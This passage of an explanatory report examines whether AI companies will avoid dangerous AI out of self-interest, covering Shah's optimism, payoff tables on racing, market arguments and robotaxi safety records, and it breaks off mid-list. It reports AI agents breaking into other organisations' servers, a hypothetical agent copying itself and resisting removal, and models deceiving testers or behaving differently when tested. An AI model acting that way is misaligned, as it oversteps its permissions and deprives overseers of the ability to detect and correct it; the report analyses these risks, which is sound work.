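# Will AI companies avoid building dangerous AI out of self-interest if safety tools are available?

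## The claim and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train and sell systems that answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers, and several of the people who run these companies, think a future system could act against its developer's intentions and cause catastrophic harm, at worst the loss of human control or human extinction. In this report, "threatening AI" means a system of that kind. The self-interest argument holds that companies will avoid building threatening AI because it would harm them too, provided they know of the danger and have a practical way to avoid it.

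Threatening AI in this sense does not include misuse. If a terrorist gets an AI system to help design a virus, the system is doing what its user asked. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, which is where threatening AI belongs.

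Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the shortest version of the argument at a press event in Paris in June 2023. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports his view that people will always be able to shut an AI down, because it has to run on machines in some data centre. He said developers also have a simpler remedy: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". LeCun also thought it too early to ask how anyone would make human-level AI safe. He compared this to asking about the safety of turbojets in 1930, before they were invented, and noted that engineers later made them extremely reliable. His argument is therefore that companies will not want to build something dangerous, and that the means of making AI safe will arrive along with the AI itself.

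Much policy relies on this claim. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards, and left legislation for later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Whether this arrangement is sensible depends on whether companies have strong reasons of their own to avoid disaster.

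Someone can accept the self-interest argument and still believe that AI is dangerous. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this point under *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, a post about LeCun's exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. The commenter distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. LeCun has made both claims, but only the second is the self-interest argument. It depends on people recognizing danger and stopping, so anyone who relies on it should want good ways of measuring danger and institutions able to slow down when the measurements look bad. The commenter thought the real disagreement was about how much warning there would be and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it.

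### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. Threatening AI would badly harm the company that made it.
2. The company would learn of the danger before it was too late to act.
3. A safer course exists, at a cost the company can bear.
4. The company would then take the safer course.

The premise about harm seems the easiest to grant. As the safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), human extinction would be just as bad for AI developers as for everyone else. The premise about learning in time is more demanding than it looks, because a company would need to know about the danger of a particular system early enough to matter, and a general belief that AI might be dangerous someday isn't enough. A safer course always exists, since a company can always decline to build, but it is unclear how much it would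 lose by doing so.

The last premise is a prediction about how companies will behave, and at least one company head has promised to behave that way. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Because the promise depends on what the company believes about safety, it protects people only if the company would find out that its belief was wrong.

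A hypothetical case shows how much the claim depends on each premise. Suppose a company has trained an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, to run other firms' computer networks. With enough access, this agent would copy itself to outside servers and resist removal. Four months of retraining would fix the problem. If all the premises hold, testers find the problem, the board sees that a release would ruin the company, and the company delays the launch by four months.

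Now change one fact at a time:

- The damage would fall on hospitals and banks, and the company would get away with a fine. The board has no selfish reason to wait.
- The agent behaves perfectly in every test and misbehaves only when it has real access. Nobody delays the launch because nobody knows.
- Retraining does not work, and scrapping the agent would bankrupt the company. The board must weigh certain ruin against possible ruin, and self-interest no longer clearly favours caution.
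- The cure works and the company can afford it, but the chief executive has promised investors a date and decides that the testers are exaggerating. The agent ships.

A dangerous agent could plausibly pass its tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

If any premise is false, self-interest alone no longer guarantees that a company will avoid building dangerous AI. A catastrophe still might not follow, because laws might stop the launch, an engineer might refuse to go along with it, or the system might turn out to be less dangerous than anyone feared. The guarantee also has to cover every company capable of building such a system, so confidence about one careful company does not justify the same confidence about the industry. If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of holding,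 given the ones before it, then all four hold at a given company about 66% of the time, and at five independent companies about 12% of the time. These numbers are made up, and real companies are not independent. They hire from one another, use similar methods and hear about one another's accidents, which would push the figure for five back up towards 66%.

### What "safe-AI tools" can mean

People who make the self-interest argument often add that tools for safe AI exist already or will exist in time. "Tools for safe AI" has two meanings, and each supports the argument differently.

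"Safety tools" can mean methods that a developer applies to a powerful AI system to make it safer or to learn whether it is safe.

- Training methods shape a model's behaviour with examples, rewards and written principles.
- Tests, or "evaluations", probe a model for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, usually before release.
- Filters block dangerous requests and answers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon.
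- Interpretability methods let researchers look inside a model at the computation behind its answers.
- Monitoring means watching a system while it works, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out.
- Containment limits what a system can reach, by keeping it off the internet or withholding passwords.
- Outside evaluation brings in people from other organisations to check the company's own findings.

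Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which precautions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework is meant to help staff decide when to use the safety tools, and does not make anything safer by itself.

A safety method can be "available" in the sense that it is published and free for anyone to copy, while a company ignores it or applies it badly. Shah, by then at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, makes this point in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*. In his view, even if humanity knows how to align AI models, meaning how to make them pursue what their developers intend, managers at the laboratories still have to pick the right methods and have the practical skill to use them.

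The phrase can also mean safer kinds of AI that pose little threat and can do the work instead of dangerous ones. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, contrasts agents with tools in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). An agent takes an objective and works out for itself how to reach it. A tool system can do almost the same mental labour, but a person has to look at the objective, decide what to do and ask the system for each piece. Grace compares the difference to doing sums in your head or on a calculator. Quick mental arithmetic helps with buying cheaper groceries, but it hardly matters for one large financial decision, because fetching the calculator takes little time compared with the decision. By analogy, people with tool systems might keep up with agents on big, slow jobs such as advanced science but fall behind where speed counts.

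A company can keep its powerful AI system and use safety tools to make it safe, or it can switch to a safer kind of AI and lose whatever abilities the substitute lacks. Either way, it gives up money, time or performance for safety. Researchers often call this loss the alignment tax, and it can be large. After an OpenAI model was involved in a security incident in 2026, the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, according to its president, Greg Brockman, in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

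### Faulty products and catastrophes

The self-interest argument is intuitive mostly because of how ordinary products work. LeCun's favourite comparison is with aircraft. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says the fear of an AI that takes over the moment someone switches it on is like imagining that someone in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people aboard without testing it. Nobody would do that. When an aircraft crashes, investigators study the wreckage, everyone knows who built it, passengers book with someone else, and the manufacturer fixes the next one. Many AI failures are similar. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer complains the same afternoon, and the company that sold it soon starts losing business.

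Customers and courts punish failures that they can see, trace to a maker and survive. A catastrophe may not fit that pattern. The harm may come years after the decision that caused it, when the managers who approved the system have been paid and have left. The fault may stay hidden, because a system that conceals it, or shows it only in rare conditions, looks the same from outside as a sound one. Or the catastrophe may leave nobody able to build an improved version.

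A warning sign falls between the two, as a smaller failure that reveals a dangerous property of a system before any catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a start-up. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic reported within days that three of its own models had broken into three other organisations during testing, though people had switched off some of the guardrails at both companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a group of more capable agents with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage. A warning sign like this can help a company learn of a danger in time, provided the company interprets it correctly and the next failure is not catastrophic.

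Catastrophes also differ from faulty products in who is harmed. An externality is harm that falls on people other than the one who decides, as when a factory pollutes a river and the towns downstream lose their clean water. Yoshua Bengio describes AI risk as an externality in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. A disaster can ruin the company that causes it and still be mostly an externality, because the company can lose no more than it has, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) also starts from this gap between the company's losses and the harm to others.

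Safety measures also set a developer back more in a race, meaning competition in which being first or ahead is worth enough to tempt developers to give up safety for speed. Four months of retraining would be a nuisance for a company with no competitors, but a company whose rival is three months behind might lose its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a race already under way, with a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money.

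### The companies in question

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In the United States in late 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed the White House accord, but no Chinese developer did. Nvidia, whose main business is the chips the five use to train their models, also signed.

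Several leaders of AI companies have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risk. Taylor quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the bad case in early 2023 as "lights-out for all of us". In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk replied, "Dario is right." Later that month Altman told the United Nations Security Council that AI could advance faster than people can monitor it. In October Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, described the recent hacking incidents as early warning shots. Rai reports both speeches in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

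LeCun, who has since left Meta, still disagrees. He argues that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he names centralised control of AI as the biggest danger.

These statements show that leaders of frontier developers take the possibility seriously, but not that they know the model now in training is the dangerous one. People who agree that the risk is real still disagree about what companies will do about it, and they hold five main positions.

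- Companies will be careful because a disaster would hit them too, and small failures will teach them what to fix before large ones arrive.
- The market punishes unsafe AI, because customers will not pay for systems that they cannot trust.
- Companies gain from taking risks whose cost falls mostly on other people.
- Competition pushes even careful companies into risk, and pledges will slow nobody until safety failures cost more than racing ahead pays, as Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* puts it.
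- Company leaders misjudge the danger, and even the more cautious companies are reckless, in the view of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*.

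## The case that companies will be careful because a disaster would hit them too

Rohin Shah made this case in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. AI Impacts interviewed him as part of a project to find out why some researchers were fairly optimistic about AI. In the published transcript, Shah expects AI systems to improve gradually, so a system able to kill everyone would come after weaker systems with similar faults. The weaker systems would fail first, in ways that people survive. (The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 were failures of this kind.) Researchers would notice the failures, work out the cause and fix it, because extinction would kill them too.

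Shah anticipated the objection that developers would patch the symptom, put the system back into service and hope for the best. He gave fairness as a counterexample. Someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, and a great deal of research on the problem followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the systems did more good than harm.

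The example doesn't fully support his argument. It shows that researchers will study a fault once somebody points it out, but no company had to give up a product because of the fault, as a company might have to with threatening AI.

### What the 90% covers

In an interview, Rohin Shah put the chance that things would go well without extra safety work at 80 to 90%, then settled on 90% while complaining that it felt far too confident. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) called the figure unusually large, and people have since cited it as a sign of optimism.

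It covers only extinction caused by threatening AI. Shah asked AI Impacts to add a note excluding other risks from AI to the transcript. He also admitted he kept forgetting a slower possibility, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems until they have no say left.

Shah's 90% figure describes a world in which the AI safety field vanishes but its past work and the conscientious AI researchers remain, so it is a fair guide to how well he thought ordinary developers would do if left alone. It is less useful for judging how much self-interest contributes, because he had other reasons for optimism. He expected more capable systems to use concepts that people also use, which would make them easier to inspect. He also doubted that they would be the single-minded maximisers of the classic arguments. In a newsletter about five months later, Shah wrote that most of his optimism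 came from thinking that researchers won't ignore warning signs and that the arguments for AI risk are not watertight. Someone who finds those arguments convincing should therefore put the chance of safety by default below 90%, even if they agree with Shah about how developers behave.

He didn't want anyone to take the number too seriously. In the LessWrong discussion under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he wrote that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%.

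Sudden progress changes the estimate drastically. Shah put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more, in a world where the best AI goes from below human level to far smarter than any person within a week. He said he trusted this number less than his others because he couldn't picture such a world. The risk depends on the size of the steps, not the calendar time. People can correct AI along the way if it goes from twice human ability to three times and then four, but they probably can't if it stays at twice human ability for a few months and someone then deploys a system at 10,000 times.

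In the LessWrong discussion he later added about five percentage points of risk for worlds with sudden progress, raising the total from roughly 10% to roughly 15%. If the risk is 10% with gradual progress and 70% with sudden progress, a total of 15% implies about a one in twelve chance of sudden progress. Someone who thinks sudden and gradual progress are equally likely would get a total of 40%.

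### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who fear an AI race often cite mutually assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because an attack by either would ruin both. They argue that if governments could accept that risk, companies might gamble with AI. Shah told AI Impacts that the comparison fails because an AI disaster also hits whoever causes it. This puzzled a commenter on LessWrong, who pointed out that mutually assured destruction would also destroy the attacker.

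Shah conceded that he had explained it badly and set out three conditions that he thought produce such a standoff.

1. Two or more actors are in competition.
2. If only one of them deploys the technology, it destroys the other and comes to no harm itself.
3. If both deploy it, both are ruined.

The first country to build a nuclear bomb could use it without facing retaliation, so every country had a reason to be first. With dangerous AI, neither of two competing developers gains by hurrying, because both die if either deploys it. The commenter accepted this difference but still thought the nuclear standoff showed that governments sometimes run grave risks, to themselves and to others, for strategic reasons. Shah agreed, though he thought that in most such cases the side that deploys alone comes out unharmed.

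His reply works best if developers know which systems are deadly. In practice, a company is more likely to be deciding how careful to be with a system that is probably safe and certainly profitable. A company that hurries may then well gain at its rival's expense, and the argument depends on how much it gains.

Shah thought a company would gain little by being first. He did not believe an AI race has a point at which someone wins. He expected capabilities to keep improving, with one developer somewhat ahead of another and the balance of power shifting gradually. He would have been surprised if the first human-level AI gave its owner anything close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. He said a system at 1,000 times human level might or might not give one. He was a bit worried that the United States and China might both believe that whoever came first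 "just wins the universe". Even then, he expected the fear of extinction to make both sides much more careful.

A colleague who discussed the interview with Shah said the lack of a finish line counts against his argument, because if nobody can ever say they have won, nobody will feel free to slow down and test. Shah said this seemed right. A race without a prize at the end could therefore be less tempting to join but also harder to leave.

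### When caution pays whatever the rival does

In his newsletter, Shah wrote that the Nash equilibrium is for every developer to be cautious, meaning that no developer would gain by abandoning caution alone. Racing a little faster brings slightly more power over the future and slightly more risk of extinction, which he called a bad trade for every developer. He gave no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

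Developers A and B each value a future in which they survive as equals at 100, and a disaster at 0. If one races while the other is careful, the racer takes 10 points from its rival. Each developer that races adds a separate 20% chance of a disaster that ruins both. Their expected payoffs are:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 100, B 100 | A 72, B 88 |
| **A races** | A 88, B 72 | A 64, B 64 |

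If only one company races, it has an 80% chance of getting 110, for an expected value of 88. If both race, neither gets ahead and they both survive only 64% of the time, so each has an expected value of 64. Company A does better by being careful whether B is careful (100 against 88) or races (72 against 64), and the same holds for B. Both therefore have reason to be careful even if they don't trust each other and no regulator steps in.

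Now suppose that each racer adds a 5% chance of disaster instead of 20%, with everything else as before.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 100, B 100 | A 85.5, B 104.5 |
| **A races** | A 104.5, B 85.5 | A 90.25, B 90.25 |

Racing is now the better choice whatever the other does, and both developers end up with about 90 when they could have had 100. A disaster would ruin them just as thoroughly as in the first table, so the risk of shared ruin isn't enough to make developers careful.

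Suppose each racer adds a risk *r* of ruin, and a lone racer takes *g* points from its rival. Against a racing rival, A expects (1 − *r*)(100 − *g*) from caution and 100(1 − *r*)² from racing, so caution is better when *r* is greater than *g*/100. Against a careful rival, caution is better when *r* is greater than *g*/(100 + *g*). In the example, these thresholds are 10% and about 9%. A developer therefore does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, if racing would add more risk of ruin than the share of its future it would lose by falling behind.

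Shah named two things that would worry him more, both of which fit this model. One is a bigger prize. If a lone racer took 90 of its rival's 100 points, the rival would do better to stay cautious than to race too only if racing added more than a 90% chance of disaster. The other is disagreement about whether the risk is real. A developer that believes the added risk is 5% when it is actually 20% will race and think that racing is sensible.

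Neither table includes anyone outside the two companies. The commenter who had questioned the nuclear comparison also made this point, arguing that most of the harm from extinction is an externality. Even China and India would each bear less than half of the deaths and suffering in the present generation, most countries would bear less than 1%, and future generations have no say. Shah agreed that developers would give extinction far less attention than they should, and said this was why he worked on AI alignment. But he thought the right level of risk, from an altruistic point of view, was well under 1%, so a 10% risk could be far too high even though humanity would probably survive.

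### What the other optimists relied on

AI Impacts interviewed several other relative optimists in the same months, including the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson. Bergal (2020) writes in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all of them seemed to expect AI to progress without a sudden jump. They put less weight on developers' fear of disaster than Shah did.

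In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guesses that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. This sounds like Shah's estimate but measures something different, and it doesn't mean a 10% chance of extinction. He reaches the figure by considering several ways people might escape harm, which he calls saving throws. There may be no real problem, or developers may be able to cope with it just by trying. Researchers may also solve it on paper in advance, and he gives that at least a one-in-three chance. If all that fails, people may decline to build AI that destroys everything they value.

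Only the last of these is the self-interest argument, and Christiano made it conditional on the evidence of danger, since people can do more when that evidence is clearer. He expected a hopeless problem to produce better evidence than existed in 2019, because researchers would try the obvious solutions and see them fail. He also warned that the saving throws are not independent, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also less likely to hold back.

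In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave was less optimistic than his place in the series suggests. He gave a 60 to 70% chance that advanced AI, once created, would pose a significant risk of harm without extra safety efforts. This is the chance of a significant risk, not of a catastrophe, so it doesn't flatly contradict Shah. The largest part of his optimism, about 40%, came from finding the arguments for AI risk unconvincing. Roughly another 40% came from expecting AI researchers to work on safety voluntarily, especially as the problems got closer. He thought they cared about making useful technology and didn't want it to do harm, which is a different motive from fear of ruin.

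He thought the field was almost obsessed with flashy results, and he did not expect researchers to pay much attention to reliability until they faced strong commercial or outside pressure. He said self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but that the risks in that case are very obvious. He would have been more worried if he had seen more signs of an arms race between the United States and China.

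In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that most things go wrong on a small scale first. Car crashes are frequent, local and fairly small, so people could wait for real crashes before working out how to prevent them. He expected AI to be similar, because innovation mostly comes in many small pieces. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which made the problem seem much less urgent to him, though that forecast now looks poor. These reasons had little to do with what companies want.

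He said in an aside that computer security experts give cautious, roughly correct warnings, and that most firms ignore them because they have more immediate business concerns. This is awkward for the self-interest argument because those firms are often risking their own data and money. They put off reducing the danger even though they know about it and can afford to act. A security breach is much milder than extinction, so the comparison doesn't settle how a company would treat a threat to its survival.

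### Patches and disguised faults

Bergal saw patching as one of the main disagreements between the optimists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Her impression was that its researchers generally expect developers to have incentives to hack around a failure and redeploy.

A commenter on Shah's newsletter pointed to image generation, where researchers used to judge generators partly by how well they captured the whole range of real pictures. Then a new kind of generator produced much more striking images but left out entire classes of pictures. Researchers embraced it, adopted new measures, and later tried to repair the gaps with what the commenter considered hacks. Shah replied that AI researchers do this only when the results don't immediately matter, and that it may be a good choice for people who want pretty pictures. He wanted to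 see cases where a careless fix had caused real harm.

Shah then asked the commenter to imagine extremely compelling evidence that any AI system using more than a certain amount of computing power would kill everyone. He assumed developers would not ignore it. He argued that whether they ignore a problem depends on how bad it would be for them and for society, and on how strong the evidence is. He considered biased systems a real problem, but not one bad enough to outweigh the systems' benefits. The long-term dangers would be very bad but were not yet obviously real, and he expected the evidence to improve if they were real.

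This argument is persuasive when someone can demonstrate the danger, but much less so when experts can still disagree about it at launch. Another commenter doubted that better evidence would persuade everyone, since people who ignore the present evidence will go on ignoring it, and a few developers who miss the problem could be enough to cause a disaster. Shah answered that there was no good evidence yet, so people's reactions so far revealed little.

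The interviewers had raised a different worry with Shah, that developers might mistake an AI system's deception for an ordinary error, the kind a model makes on unfamiliar data, and then build a bigger version with the same fault. Shah thought that almost any path to extinction would involve deception, since people would otherwise notice the problem and switch the system off. He therefore expected to see clumsy deception earlier. Developers would find that a system had withheld information, ask why, and investigate. But he admitted that he had no particular argument that they couldn't get it wrong.

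Shah's colleague thought that developers would notice the deception and then wrongly believe they had fixed it. If a real fix takes much longer than a partial one, a disaster requires only one person in charge of a large team to settle for the partial fix and deploy. Shah said that after a few failures, developers would at least know to expect deception. The colleague replied that this might not help much if the systems were also getting smarter. Shah then argued that shareholders, governments, laws, public opinion and the rest of the team would constrain the person in charge. He added that few people could command the money and skill needed, and that nobody had released smallpox yet. He accepted that none of this ruled the scenario out. His argument also relies on laws and public pressure, which a company's own fear of disaster was supposed to make unnecessary.

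Shah and Christiano told AI Impacts that they could change their minds if they learned more about how institutions had handled comparable problems. Bergal suggested looking for cases where technology developers fixed a fault even though it hurt their short-term profits.

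## The case that the market punishes unsafe AI

Shah's argument relies on developers fearing a disaster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much the same good behaviour because unsafe AI works badly and customers won't pay for it. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and organisations staying in charge of it. Their argument works even if nobody at an AI company foresees a catastrophe, as long as customers notice that a product is unreliable and keep it away from anything important.

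### How a system earns an important job

Organisations want to see a system perform well on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it. A machine with that fault would never gain anything close to the power of the "paperclip maximiser", the AI in a thought experiment that seizes all the world's resources to make more paperclips.

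Narayanan and Kapoor think this filter already works. They once listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do and helps make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores and forecasts of child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the newest kinds of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this slow adoption to safety, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will meet.

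One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly "predicting" what a doctor had already worked out. This is a reason for hospitals to be slow to adopt complex models, but it also shows that the market doesn't always keep out faulty tools, since this one was already running in hospitals when the fault came to light.

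Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", they write, though they also want regulation to strengthen this incentive.

This argument is convincing for clumsy systems. But a system that behaves well while the stakes are low, and badly once it has real power, would still be given that power. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment, and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to catch deception, and layering several defences. These measures may work, but they depend on developers and security staff, and a customer's good experience with the product adds nothing to them.

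They also hold that AI's risks come far more from its use in the world than from its development. The break-ins by Anthropic's models fit this view poorly because they happened during testing, when no customer could reject the models.

They concede that a very large company could do so much harm that its going out of business afterwards would be little consolation. For instance, an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They propose preventing any company from gaining that much control.

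### Four robotaxi companies

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that the market rewards safety is a comparison of four self-driving car companies. Alphabet's Waymo had a reputation for cautious deployment and openness, and had the best safety results. General Motors' Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. By early 2025 Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and questions from regulators, and Narayanan and Kapoor considered its future uncertain. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes.

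Cruise is the proponents' best example. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person 20 feet. According to Engadget's *Cruise lays off half its staff after GM sunsets robotaxi program*, the investigation forced Cruise to stop its service, and GM had to pay a $1.5 million fine for leaving out key details of the crash. Losing permission to operate mattered more than the fine, which was trivial for a carmaker. GM later gave up on robotaxis, laid off about half of Cruise's staff, including the chief executive, and moved others to its driver-assistance system. GM still wants to sell automation, and the Associated Press' *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026) reports that it plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road from 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac.

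Uber is a less clear example. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its careless self-driving unit two years later. But it kept its customers, and it can now sell them rides in other companies' safer robotaxis. Asianet Newsable's *UBER Stock Eyes Worst Day In Over 8 Months* (2026) puts Uber's planned spending on autonomous vehicles at more than $10 billion, although they still accounted for under 0.5% of its trips in August 2026. Most of the money will go into stakes in self-driving companies and support for their fleets, according to Hindustan Times' *Uber stock fall 4.8% as company plans $10 billion robotaxi push*, and one of Uber's partners is Waymo. The German investors' article *Uber Aktie* (2026) reports that by December Uber had also committed to buying at least 35,000 robotaxis from the carmaker Lucid.

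Waymo kept growing, and by early October 2026 it was operating in 15 American markets, with more than 4,000 driverless vehicles and over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a repost of a CNBC report. In November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets. The company says nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the construction zones.

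A federal investigation of Waymo casts more doubt on the idea that companies learn from small failures. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses, and in late 2025 the company sent out a software update to prevent this. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Shah's colleague had worried about this kind of false fix. Waymo still says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. Regulators can also easily find out when a fix has failed if the problem involves school buses.

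Tesla is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Its robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin, Texas, between June 2025 and January 2026 (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, 2026). On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The US road safety regulator opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified the car as safe (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Cybercabs reportedly had eight crashes in the following two months or so (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026).

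None of this stopped Tesla from expanding. By mid-November it had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. Tesla still has far less driverless experience. It announced its millionth mile without a human supervisor in September, when Waymo had passed 200 million, as TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* notes. Tesla's shares had fallen 18% by early October, but weak car sales are enough to explain the drop.

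Riders can reward the safer robotaxi company only if they can tell which one it is. Crash counts don't show this without the miles driven and the severity of the crashes, and Tesla has made that information harder to find. Until the spring of 2026, it asked the regulator to black out parts of its crash reports as confidential business information, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Federal records of crashes involving the driver-assistance systems in Tesla's ordinary cars are also heavily blacked out. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in those records and asked how much the public can learn from them.

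Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo had advantages besides caution, including Alphabet's money and an early start. Governments also imposed the clearest penalties. California took Cruise off the road and Waymo off the freeways before customers had much chance to switch to a competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role as small but helpful, with the threat of losing a licence always present. That seems to understate its role, since a threat that can close a company is a large part of the reason to be careful, even if regulators seldom carry it out.

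### Why social media went differently

Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample to their own argument, in which the market did not correct a safety problem. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. The companies arguably gave safety too little attention, TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

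They explain the difference mainly by whether people can trace harm to the product. When a robotaxi drives into a construction zone, there is a video showing the company's name on the car. When a teenager becomes depressed after two years on an app, the cause might be the app, school, family or something else, and researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Meanwhile, the company can keep selling advertisements. Road transport also has more than a century of safety standards behind it, though in the early decades of the car people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

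Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they do not expect the market to make both safe. They say races to the bottom, in which companies compete by neglecting safety, have been extremely common in history. Their examples include fire safety in American clothing factories, hygiene in meatpacking, and early steamboats, mines and aircraft. In each industry, companies could push the cost of accidents onto other people, and buyers or workers could not easily judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation in such cases, tailored to each sector, such as inspections, safety labels or liability for harm. They think the race ends once companies have to bear the costs themselves. Their analysis excludes military AI.

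They are therefore not claiming that markets alone make AI safe. The journalist Derek Thompson reports their view that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Steamboat boilers exploded and killed people, but legislators could still pass a law in response. A catastrophe caused by dangerous AI might not leave that opportunity. It is also unclear whether people could trace smaller harms in time. For example, a break-in by an AI agent may be traceable only if the developer keeps good logs and tells the victim.

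### Who pays for safety when firms share a model

Waymo develops its driving software and runs the taxis, so its own reputation suffers when something goes wrong. Much other AI reaches people through a chain of companies, in which one trains a model and others build products on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much each company in such a chain would spend on safety if it cared only about profit.

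Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that all use the same provider's model to run their chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider, in the basic version of the model, suffers no direct damage. The companies then move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
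2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
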